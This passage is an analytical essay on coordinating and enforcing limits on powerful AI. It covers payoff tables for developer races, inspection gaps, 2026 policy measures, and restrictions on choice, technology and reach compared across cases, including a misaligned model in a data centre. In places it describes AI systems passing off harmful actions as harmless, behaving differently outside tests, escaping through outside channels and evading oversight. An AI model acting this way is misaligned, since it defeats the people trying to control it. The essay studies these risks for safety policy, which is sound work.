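If humanity needs a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage to choose its future, the chance that it fails is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance of a world government, a 40 per cent chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 20 per cent chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must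 be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold, but does not defend a particular estimate.

Some limits survive competition even though they put those who adopt them at a disadvantage. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it could make those countries more competitive. But countries may be able to make such choices because they are wealthy now, and poorer or more closely matched competitors could not. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad, and trying to prevent one could create other risks, including the tyranny that Caplan fears.

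### Why developers drop limits they want to keep

Two AI developers can face the same pressure. Suppose each decides whether to keep its most capable agents off the internet. The limit makes catastrophe less likely for both, but a developer that drops it gets its research done faster. In arbitrary units, the payoffs might be:

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
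| **A drops the limit** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by dropping the limit whatever B does. A gets 8 instead of 6 if B keeps the limit, and 3 instead of 1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop the limit and get 3, although both would have preferred to keep it and get 6.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a joint slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace itself. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Agreeing in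 public is easy, however, and does not show that a company would keep to a limit if its rivals did not.

Verification can change the result if someone punishes cheating. Suppose inspectors catch 40 per cent of violations, and a developer loses 5 units when they catch it. The expected penalty is 2 units, which cancels the gain from dropping the limit, whatever the other developer does. If inspectors catch more than 40 per cent, both developers do better by keeping the limit. Nielsen suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, which could work similarly, but someone would still have to collect it.

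Verification can also work without a central enforcer, because a developer that discovers cheating can stop cooperating. Suppose the race lasts 12 months and the payoffs in the table are monthly. Two developers that keep the limit get 72 each. If A cheats from the start and B finds out after seven months and drops the limit too, A gets only 71. If B takes eight months, A gets 76. Quick detection removes the reward for cheating early, but even if B always finds out within two months, A still does better by cheating for the last three. This is a serious weakness, because AI systems would probably be most dangerous then.

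The problem is easier if developers believe that dropping the limit could kill them too. Suppose this belief lowers the payoff for dropping it alone from 8 to 5. Each developer then does better by keeping the limit, as long as it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will keep it too. Verification only has to provide that confidence, without punishing anyone. This does not help if one developer badly underestimates the danger. Bostrom also warns that a leading developer may have to choose between releasing an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

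### What outsiders can check

How well such an agreement works depends on what inspectors can see.

| What they want to check | What they can look for | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Buildings, electricity use and chip purchases | What the chips are calculating |
| Released products | How the model responds to tests | Different behaviour outside tests |
| Internal use of AI | Activity logs and reports from staff | Models or logs that the company conceals |
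| Small laboratories | Orders for DNA and equipment | Work with materials they already have |
| Copied model weights | Unusual file transfers | Copies on private computers |

The largest computing sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If 100,000 chips each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on the size of computing sites more easily than a limit on what agents do inside them. But electricity use would not help them find a stolen model that fits on one computer, or a small laboratory that uses little more power than an ordinary office.

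Companies can use their strongest models for research without releasing them, which is a growing problem. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legal requirement for evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company has given such access to six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is much better than testing only released products. But the company decides how long the arrangement lasts, and six people would struggle to notice a small, well-hidden project.

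### Rules and promises in late 2026

Most official measures still rely on companies to restrict themselves. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord calls for internal controls, company teams to monitor those controls, outside audits and board oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

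In December six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to dates for carrying it out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

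*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may want to keep the companies as customers. The planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would restrict reach, but the accord does not yet specify which systems a model must stay out of, and for now it does not limit choice, technology or reach.

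The US government has used more force than the accord suggests. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned after about 20 days. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The order alone imposes none of the three restrictions. Blocking a release does limit a model's reach, but it doesn't limit what the developer does with the model internally.

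The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals more directly with loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers that sign must assess this risk for their most advanced models, considering abilities such as evading oversight and self-replication, and keep it at a level they can justify as acceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code requires a process for managing risk but none of the three restrictions, though a developer might adopt any of them to meet its requirements.

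China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements impose no limits yet, but they suggest that some influential people in China see a danger that both countries would want to avoid, which would make an agreement easier to reach.

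Anthropic has gone further than its promises to the White House by delaying the main training of its next model for at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay itself imposes none of the three restrictions, because it only changes when Anthropic builds the system, but better security for the weights would limit both copying and reach.

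The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly, because smaller experiments at Anthropic and work at other companies will continue in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, but that estimate depends on a model of future AI research that nobody can test yet.

Anthropic will also temporarily limit the reach of each new leading model by waiting 14 days before using it for research into more capable AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits would total 84 days, but researchers could keep using the previous model during each one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126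 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) argues that these measures would not last long enough if making superintelligence safe takes many years. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, then resume as slowly as it can if China refuses. Dario Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could therefore pause for a few months without losing its lead, but it could not pause for years unless China did too and each country could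 check on the other.

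## The three restrictions compared on the same cases

An agreement to restrict powerful agents has to specify what it takes away from them, and the best restriction depends on the danger. A measure that stops a murderous biologist may do nothing to stop a careless one. In each of the four cases below, the restriction is in place before the danger arises, and competent, honest people enforce it.

### A lone person with an engineered pathogen

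A trained biologist wants to kill everyone and plans to make a virus deadlier and more contagious than any in nature. A restriction on technology has the best chance of stopping this. If private individuals can't own DNA synthesis machines and every supplier screens its orders, the biologist probably can't make the virus. The plan could still succeed if the biologist starts from a natural virus already in a freezer, or designs a sequence that the screening software doesn't recognise.

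A restriction on choice would have to work on the biologist, who is among the people least likely to volunteer for it. The God Machine would work on the biologist, but nobody can build one. A restriction on reach, such as prison, works only if the police identify the biologist in time, and someone working alone leaves little evidence for them to find. Arresting the biologist after the release would not stop the virus, because it spreads without further help.

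### A misaligned AI in a data centre

In one case, a leading model has picked up a harmful goal in training, and its developer is running it without knowing this. Restricting choice by building a predictor with no goals instead would have prevented the problem. Once the agent exists, a restriction on choice is much weaker. The developer can require approval for each action, but the agent can describe a harmful action as harmless.

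A ban on copying keeps the model where staff can switch it off, but it could still do harm from there, for instance by breaking into a power station's computers. Limiting its reach would block that attack. But the company built the model in order to use it, so the company will open some channel to the outside, and the usefulness dilemma applies again. The two limits work well together for present systems, because a model that gets a message out still can't move its weights, and staff who notice the message can shut the model down.

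A far more capable system might defeat both, and testing for this is hard. Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model of the problem must include at least one of the four ways out that their robot in the chalk circle had in order to be informative. Similarly, a company can't learn whether its firewall would survive an attack by testing it in a simulation where nothing can attack it.

### A laboratory accident with a replicator

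A technician in a lab that studies a self-copying organism, such as a mirror bacterium, could accidentally carry some of it out on a torn glove. A restriction on choice would not prevent this or any other accident.

Sealing a laboratory limits the organism's reach and makes such accidents rare, but the seal has to hold every day in every laboratory. If 50 laboratories each have a one in 1,000 chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is about 39 per cent. A restriction on technology is more reliable, since an organism that nobody has made can't escape. Making the organism depend on a substance that the laboratory supplies would also help, since a careless technician isn't trying to defeat the safeguard.

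### A state that builds a doomsday weapon

A government builds a weapon that would kill everyone and connects it to sensors that set it off if they detect an enemy attack. The government wants its enemies to believe the threat but doesn't want to use the weapon. The main danger is a false alarm.

None of the three restrictions reliably prevents this. Other countries can use treaties and sanctions to discourage the government from choosing the weapon, but they can't remove its ability to choose it. A ban on self-replicating technology doesn't apply if the weapon is a very large stock of nuclear bombs, and the state writes its own laws. Nobody can seal a state off from the world, and a force strong enough to disarm it would run into the enforcement regress. An attack on the weapon might also set it off.

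A narrower limit on reach is more promising. If the government removed the automatic link between the sensors and the weapon, people would have time to question an alarm, as they did in 1980. The government has a reason to agree, since its members would die too, but it also has a reason to refuse, because the link makes the threat believable.

### The results side by side

The last four columns describe the measure in the second column.

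| Case | What works best | What fails | Cost | Can people reverse it? | Ease of verification | After a single failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person with a pathogen | Technology: control of DNA synthesis | Choice, if it misses this person; reach, if the police are late | Moderate: slower research | Yes, by relaxing the checks | Good at suppliers, poor for machines already in private hands | A pandemic, which vaccines and isolation might limit |
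| Misaligned AI | Reach, with a ban on copying | Choice, once the agent exists; all three, if it is capable enough | High: a less useful system | Yes, by reopening channels | Poor without access to the company | Staff can switch off a single copy, but perhaps not many |
| Laboratory accident | Technology: never making the replicator | Choice, always; reach, sooner or later | Low for mirror bacteria, high for a broad ban | Yes, by lifting the ban | Poor in small laboratories, better for ingredients | Probably permanent spread |
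| Doomsday weapon | Reach, in part: no automatic trigger | Choice; technology, unless the weapon copies itself | Little money, but a weaker threat | Yes, and a state could do so secretly | Poor, since the link may be only software | Possibly extinction |

If a failure leaves time to respond, preparation matters as much as the restriction itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts preparations by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Preparations for biological attacks include vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that AI safety has concentrated almost entirely on prevention, and that an emergency response can also do harm. If hospitals and food suppliers depend on an AI system, people may hesitate to switch it off, so a country needs plans for managing without it.

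These preparations can keep a disaster from becoming total, but they can't undo extinction, because a society can rebuild its institutions only if some people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this distinction when it recommends independent backups for essential functions.

### How safeguards combine

No restriction covers all four cases, so an obvious response is to use several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, which calls for independent and redundant layers so that safety never depends on a single layer.

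Suppose the AI in the data centre has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three coincide only 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each failure rate comes from one shared cause, such as an agent capable enough to defeat all three. That cause is present 5 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, each safeguard fails by itself about 5.3 per cent of the time, which brings its total to 10 per cent. The chance that all three fail is then:

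P(all fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

The risk is 5 per cent, 50 times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change the risk, but one without that weakness would halve it even if it failed half the time.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the chance that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed, so they don't have to assume that the safeguards are independent. In the example, the first safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If it has failed, the agent is quite likely to be very capable, so the chance that the second fails rises to 53 per cent. If both have failed, the third fails 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that all three fail, which is again 5 per cent.

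They apply this method to four ways in which humanity might survive AI: science never produces extremely powerful systems, people ban them, the systems have harmless goals, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it rises to about 66 per cent. Their definition of "disaster" is broader than extinction. The inputs are illustrative, so the range mainly shows how much the result depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

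All of this assumes that the agent has to get past every safeguard. If each one guards a separate route, such as the network, human helpers and laboratory orders, a single failure is enough to let the agent through. With three such routes and the same 10 per cent failure rate, the chance that at least one is open is 27 per cent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven methods for making AI systems safe might fail under seven conditions, including early deception, collusion between systems and sudden jumps in ability. Three methods that train a model on feedback from people or other AI systems shared almost all their weaknesses, while Bengio's Scientist AI had very different ones. Its main problem was that a developer using it would probably have a less capable system than its rivals. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often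 prefer a less reliable method with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with the same weaknesses, which agrees with the arithmetic above. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not experiments.

### Aguirre's limit on combining strengths

A safeguard against an agent that can defeat every other safeguard would have to stop anyone from building that agent. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes something close to this. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute dangers come from AI systems that combine three properties:

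- **Autonomy:** the system carries out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight.
- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for.
- **Intelligence:** it performs at the level of a human expert.

Humans have all three strengths, and Aguirre thinks this is why people are so effective and why a system with all three could replace them. A system that lacks one is easier to control. A self-driving car acts alone but can only drive, and a brilliant adviser that can't act needs a person to carry out its plans. Aguirre would therefore let companies build systems with one or two of these strengths and use them as tools. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he admits that some cures would come later. But people can still build the more powerful system once they know how to do so safely, whereas they can't undo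 a disaster.

The detailed rules are less absolute than this suggests. Developers would have to register a system strong in two of the properties before training it. For a system strong in all three, they would need government approval of a safety plan before training and a guarantee of limited risk before release. They would also have to pay for any harm such a system caused, even if nobody was at fault. The rules' only outright ban would apply to models that use more than 10²⁷ calculations in training or 10²⁰ per second in operation, and countries could agree to lift it. Aguirre would separately forbid systems that replicate and evolve or that are designed to escape confinement, which amounts to a limit on technology and reach.

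The computing limits are the easiest part to enforce because very few companies make the chips. A chip could be designed to stop working unless it regularly received a new permission, and several independent bodies might have to sign each one. No single enforcer would then control the chips, and a breakdown in the system would stop the AI instead of releasing it.

Aguirre admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and people may easily turn a general and intelligent adviser into an agent by adding a wrapper. The rules partly deal with this by treating a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. But most general systems with expert ability would then count as having all three properties, so companies could freely build far fewer powerful tools.

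A system with fewer strengths can also be deadly. Aguirre accepts that a system expert in virology might need stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, and the lone biologist would want exactly that kind of system. Aguirre would also let developers combine limited parts into a whole that is both general and highly capable, so safety would depend on people staying in control of the whole.

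The computing limits would weaken with time too. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, a model that needed 10²⁷ calculations would need a tenth as many after two and a half years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits. They would also be starting late, because the leading agents of 2026 arguably have all three strengths already. It is harder to withdraw a product that people rely on than to forbid one that doesn't exist yet.

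### The doomed rock climber

In the cases so far, the worst a restriction could do was fail, but the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025) that safety measures may make the outcome worse. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because chalk can't prevent the fall and can only help her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

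They think AI safety has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

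It follows that we should not provide safety measures. Premises 2 and 3 are about expectations, so a few lucky exceptions don't refute them. Suppose a failure now would kill 20,000 people, and a safeguard would postpone the failure until AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. The safeguard would raise the expected number of deaths from 20,000 to 800 million.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply. *Optimism* is the reply that the first premise is false because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his coauthors doubt this for three reasons. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends on fallible things such as programmers, regulators and power switches. The second, which they call the perfection barrier, is that near-perfect safety gets harder with each step, just as a dartboard target gets harder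 to hit as it shrinks, while doing damage takes no precision. The third is that if AI helps with both safety and harm, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad period may be enough to cause extinction.

To argue for *mitigation* is to reject the second premise. We could put a net under the climber, or limit the damage that an AI system does when it fails. The reply is that the same three problems apply, and that damage is harder to undo than to prevent. Anyone can make ripples by throwing a stone into a pond, but cancelling them would take extraordinary precision, and deaths can't be undone at all. There is room for one kind of exception. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth providing.

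*Holism* replies that we should consider everything that happens, not just the first failure. It takes three forms:

- A serious first failure might teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that fallible people would have to apply the lessons.
- The benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. They consider this a gamble on effects that nobody can predict.
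- If catastrophe is coming whatever we do, we should at least save people along the way. They answer that we can't be sure it is coming, and that AI which seems safe may attract money that brings it sooner.

They illustrate the last reply with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right.

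This example damages their argument more than they acknowledge, because it shows that the size of the first disaster is the wrong thing to minimise. An early failure helps only if it stops the climb. If AI companies would carry on after killing 20,000 people, withholding the safeguard adds those deaths without preventing the later ones. Their answer about repeated climbs doesn't solve this problem, since a series of small disasters can still end in the large one. But if an early failure would end the climb, the argument is very strong. In the example with 800 million expected deaths, the safeguard would then be worth having only if it prevented failure altogether more than 99.997 per cent of the time.

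### When a restriction is like chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to locking doors or sterilising surgical instruments, because a lock doesn't help anyone commit more dangerous burglaries. Screening DNA orders is similar, since it doesn't make viruses deadlier. A sealed laboratory is different, because scientists who trust it may work with more dangerous organisms.

The argument applies best to containment and human approval for AI agents, since a company that trusts its firewall will run a more powerful model behind it. *AI Survival Stories* gives a reason to expect this. Researchers with a perfectly controlled system can usually gain a lot of power by giving up a little control, and the temptation to do so may become overwhelming.

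A limit on how powerful AI may become has the opposite effect, because it keeps the climber near the ground. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page objected that the central safety measure people argue for is a pause or a halt, which the climber story represents very poorly. This is a fair objection to the story but not to the conclusion. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves suggest that their argument might support a ban on some AI research or limits on hardware. The argument also doesn't apply to building predictors instead of agents, unless developers use the predictors as guardrails that make stronger agents seem safe enough to run. A ban on uncontrolled copies resembles the handles, because it may make a company more willing to use a powerful model, but it also makes the model easier to switch off when something goes wrong.

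A ban can still fail if it covers the wrong stage of AI development. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, point out that if governments banned only the use of advanced AI, investors could fund research while they waited for the ban to end. Society would then face much more powerful systems all at once, without having tested weaker ones in the real world.

Safeguards may also remove the warnings that would lead to a ban. In a scenario from *AI Survival Stories*, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend more work on turning accidents and near accidents into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let every accident happen.

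Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, that a very large one might come too late, and that a deceptive system might give no warning. They would rather use anger about jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban, though they admit that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power.

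The incidents of July 2026 suggest that near accidents can change behaviour without anyone dying. OpenAI and AISI both tightened their rules on internet access afterwards. These changes fall far short of a ban, but they came from publishing what had gone wrong, which doesn't require giving up any safeguard.
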